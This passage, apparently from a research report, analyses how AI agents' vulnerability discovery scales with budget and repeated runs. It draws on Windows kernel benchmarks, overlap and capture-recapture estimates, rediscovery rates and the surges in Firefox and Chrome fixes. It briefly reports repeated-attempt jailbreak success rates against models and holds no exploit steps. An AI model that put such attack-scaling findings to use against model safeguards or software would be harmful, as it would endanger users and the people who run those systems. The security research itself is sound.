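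The data matched this explanation. On mathematics problems and on attempts to make models answer harmful requests, individual failure rates fell exponentially while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model that answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. With no very hard requests left, the average success rate of attacks on it rose faster than a power law.

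These gains are useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues had another model attempt mathematics problems repeatedly. It produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. Automatic methods for choosing the final answer, such as taking the most common one, were right on only 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. Bug hunters can avoid this difficulty when a bug crashes the program, because they can run the input and see the crash.

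### Hunting for unknown bugs in Windows

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called DeepBinary to measure how many new bugs an agent finds if it keeps searching the same program, which a success rate on known tasks doesn't show. They ran seven models on 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in 84 campaigns. Six of these parts handle files and disks, three handle requests from local programs, and three handle network traffic.

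Windows is closed-source, so the agents had only the compiled programs. They used a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, and a debugger for examining crashes. They had no internet access, so they could not look up known bugs. The prompt contained the target's name and a request for every distinct crash, but no hint about where to look. Each agent had to keep working until it had written 3 million tokens, including its reasoning, which took about a day on average.

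For each bug, the agent submitted a program that caused the crash and an explanation of the fault. An automated judge ran the program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. A language model then checked the explanation against the evidence and removed duplicates using the minimal-fix rule that Klees and colleagues proposed. This rule avoids most of the overcounting common in fuzzing.

The judging model, GPT-6 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and it found the most bugs. Bias towards its own reports seems unlikely to have affected the results much, because Claude Opus 5 gave almost identical verdicts on test reports with known answers, and human reviewers changed only 10 of the 334 verdicts in the main comparison.

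Of the 334 reports, 248 described a bug that the same model had not already reported. The table shows when each model found its bugs and what they cost at list prices for tokens. Token counts are per campaign, so one million in the table means 12 million across the 12 targets.

| Model | Bugs in the first 2 million tokens | Bugs in the third million | Average cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | $37 |
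| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 |

Grok and DeepSeek slowed down sharply. In successive millions of tokens, Grok found 18, 6 and 1 bugs, and DeepSeek found 10, 7 and 2. Going from 2 million tokens to 3 million is about 0.6 of a doubling, so if the yield per doubling had stayed constant, Grok would have found three or four bugs in the last million instead of one, and DeepSeek four instead of two.

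Grok submitted 12 reports in the second million and 12 in the third, but only one of the last 12 was a new, valid bug. Counting reports would have hidden this slowdown, just as counting crashes can in fuzzing.

Average costs also understate what the last bugs cost. Spending was almost even throughout the campaigns, so the one bug Grok found in the final million cost about $1,400, more than eight times its average cost per bug.

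Sol, by contrast, found 51 bugs in the first million tokens, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. If each doubling of tokens had yielded the same number of bugs, Sol would have found about 13 in the third million. The 43 bugs cost roughly $33 each, slightly less than Sol's average. Kimi and GLM also found bugs faster in the last million tokens than before, but they found so few that this could easily be chance.

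Many of these bugs would be of limited use to an attacker. The benchmark required only a crash, not a working exploit, and the judge classed 64 of the 248 as bugs that might let someone run code remotely or gain higher privileges. DeepSeek still had the lowest cost per bug in this more serious group, at about $23, compared with $180 for Sol and $820 for Grok.

### Why Sol's curve did not flatten

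The choice of targets partly explains these results. Of the 12 programs, the three that read the structure of an attached disk contained 75% of all the bugs found. Sol found 99 of its 116 bugs in those three. Its curve therefore mostly reflects three campaigns against programs with many bugs, and Sol may have been far from finding them all.

But Grok also found most of its bugs (19 of 25) in the same three programs, and it still slowed down. Sol found five times as many bugs in those programs, so Grok's curve flattened because Grok was running out of bugs it could find, even though many remained.

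Kim and colleagues found further evidence of this in Microsoft's later updates. They identified 228 vulnerabilities in the tested version that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months. Together, the seven models found bugs matching only 58 of those fixes.

Sol also ran about 13,300 experiments on the target machines to test its ideas and caused 431 crashes, while Grok ran about 1,400 and caused 55. The number of experiments does not fully explain the difference, because GLM ran almost as many as Sol and caused only 76 crashes.

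Reading more code didn't help much either. Across the 84 campaigns, the number of functions an agent read had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found (−0.04). An agent can read faulty code without finding the bug, just as a fuzzer can execute it without triggering the bug. GLM read 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a bug, but reported bugs in only 13 of them.

Another possible explanation is that Sol learned as it worked. Once an agent understands how a disk format is laid out and has written scripts to produce damaged disks, it can test its next idea with much less effort. A greybox fuzzer benefits from its growing corpus in a similar way, and Sol's late surge resembles the one in Böhme and Falk's runs on libxml2. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

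Sol's surge may also not be repeatable. Cost limited the main comparison to one campaign per model and target. The researchers repeated Sol's campaigns only up to 2 million tokens, and nobody has repeated the third million. Three sets of campaigns with the same disassembler averaged 46 bugs in the first million tokens and 24 in the second, so the early slowdown looks real.

Even the early slowdown depended on the tools. With two other disassemblers, Sol found about as many bugs in the second million tokens as in the first, and its average totals were 85 and 87 instead of 70. Without a disassembler, it found 23 bugs in 2 million tokens, half as many as it normally found in 1 million.

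A range of 1 to 3 million tokens covers only 1.6 doublings, which is too short to tell a straight line from a curve that will soon flatten. The extra tokens also went to longer runs rather than more copies. An agent that keeps running can build on what it has already learned, while a new copy starts from nothing and may find the same easy bugs again. Three copies with a million tokens each could therefore find far fewer distinct bugs than Sol's 116, depending on how much their finds overlap.

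### Where larger budgets helped little

Kernel crashes give an agent clear feedback, but business-logic flaws usually don't cause a crash. One such flaw might let a user create an access token for someone else's account. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 real business-logic flaws and disguised the applications so that models couldn't easily recall published reports about them. Six agents had up to 20 minutes and $5 per attempt, and the best found the flaw in 23% of its attempts.

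The researchers then took ten flaws that all six agents had missed, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, covering three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so the larger budget can account for at most three successes. The other five came from trying again or from using a newer model.

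In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets and two-factor authentication, none of which led to the flaw. In the main experiment, agents failed most often because they didn't work out which rule the application was supposed to enforce, and an agent that doesn't know what would count as a violation gains little from more time.

This test was much harder than AISI's. Every agent had already failed on all ten flaws, the time limit rose by only 1.6 doublings, and the model providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the attempts. The result is good evidence that a moderately larger budget doesn't turn most failures on hard logic flaws into successes, but it doesn't show how success on typical logic flaws would grow with budget.

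Comparisons between different agents can also make spending look useless. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) studied 200 attempts to find crashes in open-source programs. With the same model and the same ten tasks, the OpenCode agent succeeded every time for a total of $8.58, while the Cybench agent succeeded half the time for $49.34. Much of the difference probably comes from the harness. Cybench cut off its older history when it ran out of room, which may have forced it to repeat work. Failed attempts also tend to run longer, so failure can itself increase spending.

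*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) avoided this problem by calculating what each completed run would have achieved with a lower spending limit. Success on a set of hacking tasks rose with the budget. On a defensive exercise, in which agents investigated records of an attack, models that spent more didn't necessarily score higher.

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports the clearest null result for parallel attempts. Nie, Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether code is vulnerable, then asked it the same question 1, 4, 8 or 16 times and took the majority answer. More queries brought no consistent improvement, and the researchers concluded that this kind of scaling is unnecessary for detecting vulnerabilities.

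That conclusion is too broad, because a majority vote discards the rare successes that make repeated attempts valuable. Suppose a model reports a certain flaw in 30% of its answers. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of 16 independent answers will report it, but a majority vote will almost always label the code safe. An agent that can confirm a flaw by crashing the program needs only one correct answer.

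## Whether independent searches find the same bugs

Suppose one copy of an AI agent finds 30 bugs in a program in a day. If a hundred copies all find the same 30, the extra 99 only speed up the search, because each bug is found as soon as the first copy reaches it. If no two copies find the same bug, the hundred find 3,000. Real searches fall in between, and the value of another copy depends on the overlap, the share of bugs that two separate searches both find.

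The chance that a second, independent run finds a bug the first run found is that bug's detection rate. Larger searches overlap more because they have a better chance of finding each bug. In Böhme and Falk's simulated program, where doubling the number of machines finds about 31 more bugs, two separate fleets of equal size would overlap as follows.

| Machines in each fleet | Bugs each fleet finds | Bugs both find | Overlap |
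|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 22 | 49% |
| 32 | 183 | 152 | 83% |
| 1,024 | 339 | 308 | 91% |

Two short runs that find mostly different bugs can thus grow into two large searches that find almost the same ones. Low overlap between single runs is a good reason to add a second run, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful a thousandth would be.

### Eleven runs of one model

The best data on repeated runs of an AI agent come from Kim and colleagues, who ran GPT-6 Sol eleven times on the same 12 parts of Windows. Nine runs used one of three disassemblers, with three runs for each. Another run had a disassembler but no symbols, the names that help a reader make sense of compiled code, and one had no disassembler. They then checked which findings still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the agents had searched.

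The eleven runs made 324 findings that still did, or about 29 per run. After the researchers merged duplicates, 125 distinct bugs remained, so the eleven runs together found about 4.2 times as many bugs as an average run. At least 58 of the 125 turned up in only one run, and the other 67 turned up in an average of four runs each.

The totals for one run and eleven, about 3.5 doublings apart, are only two points and can't determine the shape of a curve. They fit both a straight line that gains 28 bugs per doubling and a power law in which each doubling raises the total by 52%. Extended to 1,024 runs, the line predicts about 300 bugs and the power law about 1,900.

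These runs also used different tools, which probably led Sol to different bugs and made the overlap lower than it would be among identical copies. The count also leaves out every bug that Microsoft fixed during the nine months. Other people evidently found many of those, so Sol's runs may have overlapped more on them than on the bugs that remained unfixed.

### Copies of one model or a mix of models

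In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, seven models, run once each, made 110 findings that survived the nine months. These came to 70 distinct bugs. Only 16 of the bugs were found by more than one model, and an average of 3.5 models found each of those. Sol found 46 of the 70, and the other six models added 24.

Running the best model, Sol, repeatedly found more bugs per dollar than running seven different models. The seven-model comparison cost $26,000 in tokens and found 70 surviving bugs, while eleven runs of Sol cost roughly $30,000 and found 125. But most of the other models were much weaker than Sol, so these results don't show whether a mix of equally good models would find more than repeated runs of one.

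The models often missed one another's bugs even when they had looked at the faulty code. For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had looked at the faulty function by the same point in its own campaign but never reported a bug there. In one case, GLM reported a bug after about 600,000 tokens, while all six other models had read the function within their first 58,000 tokens and not reported it.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a commercial study that found even less overlap. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one model.

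This is weak evidence. Echo sells security services, and outsiders can't check its findings because it didn't name the projects. Many of the issues are only potential ones. When Echo tested 55 that the models had rated as high or critical, it confirmed 31 as high. Mistaken reports lower the measured overlap because two models rarely make the same mistake. The results also don't show how much two runs of the same model would have differed, and Kim and colleagues' data suggest they could differ a lot.

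### A fuzzer and an agent on the same code

A fuzzer and an AI agent search in very different ways, so they might find different bugs. Groß (*Fuzzers vs. AI*, 2026) tested this at Google on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google routinely searches new V8 code with both Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite bug. The table shows what each reported from April to September 2026.

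| | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that developers fixed | 37 | 45 |

Which tool appears to do better depends on the row. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were duplicates or needed no action. The last row counts only vulnerabilities with at least one code change that refers to the report, and excludes known duplicates and intended behaviour.

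In these production records, 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapped, so the two tools together found about 70 different ones. In dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated an overlap of roughly 60%.

The production figure is probably too low, as Groß acknowledges, because the records miss duplicates. In May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day when the crash stopped happening. Most likely, another report had described the same bug with a slightly different crash signature, and the fix for that bug had stopped both crashes. Nobody linked the two reports, so the duplicate wasn't recorded.

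In production, timing also affects which tool finds a bug. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a code change within hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day. If developers fix a bug after the first report, the slower tool can't find it, so production results can understate how many bugs both tools would find. A test on old bugs avoids this problem but may overstate the overlap, because a model could have learned about those bugs in training.

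Even at 60% overlap, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one method, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison doesn't show which would find more bugs for the same money, because Google has not tuned either system to minimise the cost per bug.

### Estimating what remains

Overlap also helps to predict what further searching will find. If a search mostly turns up bugs it has seen before, the next run will probably add little. Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on this:

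chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of finds so far, including repeats, and f₁ is again the number of bugs found exactly once. Suppose 20 runs make 60 finds of 25 distinct bugs, and 6 of those bugs were each found by only one run. The next find has about a 6/60, or 10%, chance of being new. Each run makes three finds on average, so the next run should add about 0.3 new bugs.

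The same reasoning helps to choose between the two curves for Sol. Whichever of its eleven runs comes last adds only the bugs that no other run found. There were at least 58 such bugs, so the last run adds an average of at least 58/11, or about five. The straight line predicts slightly fewer than four and the power law about seven. The yield per doubling was therefore probably still rising, although the differences between Sol's tools could explain some of this.

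Good–Turing estimation doesn't show how many bugs remain. A 10% chance of a new find could come from one fairly easy bug or from thousands of very rare ones. Capture–recapture is a way to estimate that number. Ecologists use it on animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

For bugs, the two catches are two independent searches. Suppose that one finds 40 bugs, the other finds 30, and 20 bugs are in both lists. The first search found two-thirds of the second search's bugs, so it has presumably found two-thirds of all the bugs, which makes 60 in total. The two searches have found 50 between them, leaving 10. In general, the estimated total is

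N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found and m is the number they share.

### Why the totals are unreliable

The formula assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, or at least that the bugs one search finds easily are no easier than the rest for the other search. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs and 80 hard ones, and any search has a 90% chance of finding each easy bug and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Two searches would find about 26 bugs each and share about 17, almost all of them easy. The formula would then give a total of about 40 bugs, although the program has 100.

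Specialised searches cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Suppose that half of the 100 bugs corrupt memory and the other half are logic errors. If a fuzzer finds 80% of the first kind and 5% of the second, and an agent does the reverse, they share only about four bugs and the estimate exceeds 450. A low overlap between a fuzzer and an agent may therefore mean that they find different kinds of bugs, rather than that many bugs remain.

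In Windows, Kim and colleagues' seven models found roughly 128 bugs, including 70 that Microsoft had not fixed and about 58 of the 228 that it had. The formula gives a total of about 500, of which some 200 would have been found by neither the models nor Microsoft. But the two lists contain different kinds of bugs. Microsoft had fixed the fault behind just ten of the models' 70 findings that could only crash the computer. The overlap may therefore be low because Microsoft gives such bugs little priority, in which case 500 is too high.

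Mistaking shared bugs for separate ones also inflates the estimate. Kim and colleagues had agents reproduce ten known bugs, and the resulting 48 crashes fell into 20 groups when sorted by the chain of function calls. Comparing crashes this way would therefore count many shared bugs as separate. In the example with 40 and 30 bugs, failing to recognise half of the 20 shared bugs would double the estimated total to 120 and raise the estimated number remaining from 10 to 60.

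Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects the idea of counting undiscovered vulnerabilities. Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Spring argues from this and related results that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability also depends on the owner's security policy. For example, an internet name server that answers queries from anyone may be doing its job or may be badly configured.

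The point about policy is good, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular program has unlimited bugs. It shows that no single method works for every program, and a given program can still have a small, finite number of bugs. Infinitely many inputs may trigger the same bug, and the minimal-fix rule counts them all as one.

A narrower estimate also avoids most of the difficulty. Böhme estimates only what a given fuzzer could find with a given way of detecting faults, which fixes what counts as a discovery. To test whether the estimates would still be accurate for a fuzzer that learns as it runs, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs, even though the inputs weren't independent.

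That reply works better for estimating what the next stretch of a search will find than for estimating the total. In later tests by Liyanage and colleagues, coverage after a week exceeded almost every ceiling predicted after a day. Good–Turing estimation assumes only that the next few runs will resemble the previous ones.

### How often someone else finds the same bug

For an attacker who keeps a vulnerability secret, the main concern is whether someone else will find it. Security researchers measure this as a rediscovery rate, the chance that another party finds a known vulnerability within a certain time. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate, published by the research organisation RAND in 2017, that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, a secret vulnerability has about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within 90 days,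 and the chance reaches 50% after nearly 12 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found a much higher rate in the same year. In their records of vulnerabilities in browsers and other software, 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. At 20% a year, the chance that someone else has found a given bug reaches one half after about three years. The two estimates cover different bugs. People who hoard vulnerabilities have reason to keep the ones that others are unlikely to find, while public records include many that are easier to find.

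Finders and developers usually agree to keep a vulnerability secret, commonly for 90 days, while the developers prepare a fix. This embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the bug in the meantime.

Since AI agents became widespread, some developers have reported far more collisions. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba get more than one report, but invalid reports tended to be wrong in different ways. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, a Linux company, saw independent groups using language models report the same issue during the embargo. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended.

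By contrast, ROI AI (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of Samba's bugs are reported twice, about a quarter of all its reports are repeats, and at that rate twelve reports would have a 3% chance of containing no repeats. But a different project may receive fewer duplicates, and busy developers don't always tell a reporter that someone else reported the bug first.

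Collisions can increase simply because more people are searching. Lbath and colleagues report that public vulnerability records from January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and that 70% of the credits went to people who had none before. If 2.6 times as many people search, each as likely as before to find a given bug, a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% rises to about 14%, and a rate of 15% rises to about 34%. With the higher starting rate, the increase in searchers could therefore explain a figure like Samba's even if AI has not made people's searches more alike.

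Duplicate reports also show overlap only among people who report their bugs. They miss bugs that attackers find and keep secret, so the Windows experiment is a closer substitute. Within nine months of the tested version's release, Microsoft had fixed the bugs behind 48 (75%) of the seven models' 64 more serious findings.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates, because it counts a bug once for each model that found it, which gives extra weight to easily found bugs. Prior knowledge probably explains little of the figure, since the dates of the fixes and of the models' training suggest that at most 27 of the 248 findings could have come from a fix that a model had already seen. So somebody else also found most of the serious bugs that these agents could find.

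## Whether heavily tested software is running out of bugs

Within nine months, Microsoft had fixed most of the serious Windows bugs that Kim and colleagues' agents found. Such fixes make software safer if vulnerabilities are sparse, because the next searcher will find little, but they hardly matter if vulnerabilities are dense, because the next searcher will just find different ones. Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about which is the case.

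Suppose an attacker secretly knows of one vulnerability in a program, and the developers find and fix 40. If the program has 50 vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, there is an 80% chance that the developers fixed the one the attacker knows. If it has 50,000, the chance is less than 0.1%.

### Rescorla's doubts

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned in 2004 whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities reduced harm at all. Publishing one, even together with a fix, lets attackers break into every machine whose owner is slow to install it. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability. In that case a small group exploits it in private, and the public attacks follow once word gets out. Publishing therefore reduces harm only if

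p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the vulnerability. With p at 10%, the private attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as the public ones. If vulnerabilities are dense, p is close to zero and the condition almost never holds.

Rescorla tested whether four operating systems were running out of vulnerabilities by counting reports in a public database from May 2003, quarter by quarter after each system's release. The totals were 111 for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 51 for Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 for FreeBSD 4.0. Fitted trend lines showed no statistically significant decline for any of the four. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and reports clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

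Rescorla's data are weak evidence that the rate of vulnerability discovery is constant, because the FreeBSD and Red Hat data sets were too small to distinguish even a steep decline from chance. The fitted line for FreeBSD falls from about five vulnerabilities a quarter to about one in roughly three years, and the line for Red Hat falls from about eight to between one and two. Windows NT is a better example of a constant rate, with almost seven years of data and no sign of a decline. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not exclude a constant rate.

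### The OpenBSD measurements

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) repeated the test with better data. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the version that introduced each one. This separated flaws in old code from flaws in new code. Of the 140, 87 were already in the first version studied.

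Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a slow but statistically significant drop. Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported, and 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how failures decline as developers fix faults. Only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. In that model, the total number of faults found grows with the logarithm of time, much like Böhme and Falk's straight line. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024 over seven and a half years. On the same curve, the rate would take roughly another 14 years to halve again.

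They also used the model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities. That figure is hard to interpret because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so there is no total to take a percentage of. The curve is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since vulnerabilities get harder to find, as they should if the supply is shrinking, but enough further searching always finds another one.

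The low density of reported vulnerabilities suggests that many remained in the code. People had reported 6.6 vulnerabilities per million lines, while a rule of thumb that Ozment and Schechter cite puts ordinary defects in well-written code at 3,000 to 6,000 per million lines. If just one defect in a hundred were a vulnerability, there would be 30 to 60 per million lines, about five to nine times the number reported.

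Neither study could measure effort, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking or for how long. A decline might therefore mean that the bugs were running out or that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

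Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, though newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. By 2020, the evidence for at least some depletion of bugs, including in Firefox, looked fairly good.

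### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in its Firefox browser in 2025. The monthly count stayed between 17 and 31, according to figures that Willison (2026) read off Mozilla's chart. The counts for the next four months were very different.

| Month | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
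| April 2026 | 423 |

The rise began when Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla the results. The two-week search found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports more than 100 bugs filed in total, including those with no effect on security. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This first evaluation found 271 vulnerabilities, all fixed in Firefox 150, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

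Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives a fuller account. Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure and ran many copies in parallel, each looking for bugs in one file. The agent had to produce a test case demonstrating each bug, which removed most of the false reports that had made earlier AI audits impractical.

One of the bugs had been in the XML transformation code for 20 years, and another had been in a form element for 15. A tiny test page could trigger a third if it had a table with an unusual setting and more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed that bug for years, presumably because random changes rarely produce that combination.

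Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of memory error and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit it, so a bug can be rated high without a working exploit. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs several bugs to take over the machine.

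Older methods were also still finding bugs. Besides the 271, Mozilla's April fixes included 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 that it found itself. About a third of the 111, or roughly 37, came from fuzzing and other techniques that didn't use the AI harness. That is more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in any month of 2025.

### Chrome and OpenSSL

Google's Chrome team reported a similar jump in *Stronger with every update* (July 2026). The team fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major releases combined. Those earlier releases averaged fewer than 47 fixes each, compared with 536 for these two. An agent also found a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years and would have let a compromised web page process read the user's files.

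These are counts of fixes, and AI had sped up fixing as well. Language models now draft candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities, and Google credits the models with much of the increase. Some of the 1,072 fixes may therefore be for a backlog of bugs that developers cleared quickly, including bugs reported by outsiders. By March 2026, Google had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025.

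OpenSSL is a smaller program, and people had tested it even more heavily. AISLE, a company that searches for vulnerabilities with AI, found all twelve of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Ten of them had 2025 numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Including three from the previous autumn, AISLE had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities numbered in 2025. Three of the twelve dated from between 1998 and 2000. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that fuzzers had already run on this code for millions of CPU-hours.

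The three projects are strong evidence that a flat curve for one method is a poor guide to what another will find. At the end of 2025, extending Firefox's monthly counts would have given a forecast of about 20 fixes for the following April. That was reasonable for the old methods, but the actual total was 20 times higher. Shi and colleagues' finding that Firefox had become less vulnerable was probably also right for people searching with the tools of 2020.

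Long-lived bugs have also turned up in OpenBSD. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists some among Mythos Preview's finds, so the slow decline that Ozment and Schechter measured did not mean that the old code was nearly clean.

### What the counts leave out

None of this evidence shows the yield from each doubling of search effort. The Mythos count for Firefox is twelve times the Opus count, but the model, the harness and the length of the search all changed between the two. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of running them, but doesn't report a token or machine budget. Some of the increase could come from searching more.

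Pesoli and colleagues complain that announcements like these stress what a model can do and rarely its cost. They propose counting the cost of each confirmed vulnerability as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × share confirmed)

Checking reports can make up most of this cost. A scan might cost $10,000 to run and produce 1,000 reports, each of which takes $50 of an engineer's time to check. If 300 are real, each confirmed vulnerability costs $200. If a second scan also produces 1,000 reports but only 30 are real, each costs $2,000, even though the AI costs the same to run. The first sign of diminishing returns can therefore be that engineers spend more time checking false reports for each real vulnerability they confirm.

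People who search for bugs also choose which results to announce. A company that finds twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL has good reason to publicise them, while one that searches another library and finds nothing probably won't mention it. An agent would therefore find less in a typical well-tested program than the well-known cases suggest. This matters less for Firefox and Chrome, whose developers publish their fixes whoever finds the bugs, but Mozilla and Google can spend more money on searching than most projects can.

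### Scanning the same code again

If vulnerabilities are sparse, a second AI scan of the same code should find far fewer new ones. In the last of Sol's eleven searches of the same Windows code, most findings were repeats, but about five were new.

Google rescans Chrome because a model takes a different path on each scan and because newer models find bugs that older ones missed. Its July account doesn't break down the bugs by scan, so it is unclear how much the later scans added.

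The Firefox record for the second half of 2026 is more informative but hard to interpret. Antipov (2026) reported in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* that a release at the end of September fixed 76 vulnerabilities. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported that Firefox 159, released a month later, had 167 security fixes, dozens of them for bugs found with OpenAI's tools. Both figures are below April's 423 and far above the 2025 average, but the second is higher than the first.

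Comparing single Firefox releases with the April figure makes the decline look steeper than it was. The April figure is a total for a whole month. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release now covers less time.

Mozilla also changed how it reports memory errors that it finds internally. It used to group them under a single CVE number, and in Firefox 150, three numbers covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Firefox's CVE count could therefore rise between April and October even if Mozilla was finding fewer bugs.

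Chrome's later figures have a similar problem. Google was moving to a major release every two weeks with weekly security updates in between, so one update contains only a small part of a month's fixes. *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that updates to the two browsers at the end of September fixed just over 100 vulnerabilities between them. That count is not directly comparable with the 536 fixed in a single summer release.

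EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, months after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos had found. Ecologists can estimate an animal population by removing the animals they catch and measuring how fast the catch falls. By the same method, if OpenAI's search had been as thorough as the first, the fall from 271 to 81 would imply about 390 vulnerabilities in all, with about 35 still to be found.

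That estimate could easily be far too low. If OpenAI spent 30% as much effort as the Mythos search, it found bugs at the same rate per unit of effort, and the number remaining could be almost anything. The two models may also be good at finding different bugs, and Mozilla had added new code between the searches. Without knowing the budgets, the 81 finds show only that the first search missed a substantial number of bugs or that developers had since added more.

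Smaller finds also continued in Chrome. OpenAI's *expanding daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an extensive study of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, using GPT-5.6-Cyber. The study found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that could be combined to escape one of the engine's protective barriers. Google already searched V8 routinely with Fuzzilli and Big Sleep. Two finds from an extensive study could mean that bugs in V8 are getting harder to find, but they also show that these tools had missed something serious.

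何 (2026) reported in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes still took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort by late November, compared with about 10% a year earlier. This doesn't show that agents were still finding bugs as fast as in April, because fixing a backlog can keep effort high for a while after discoveries slow.

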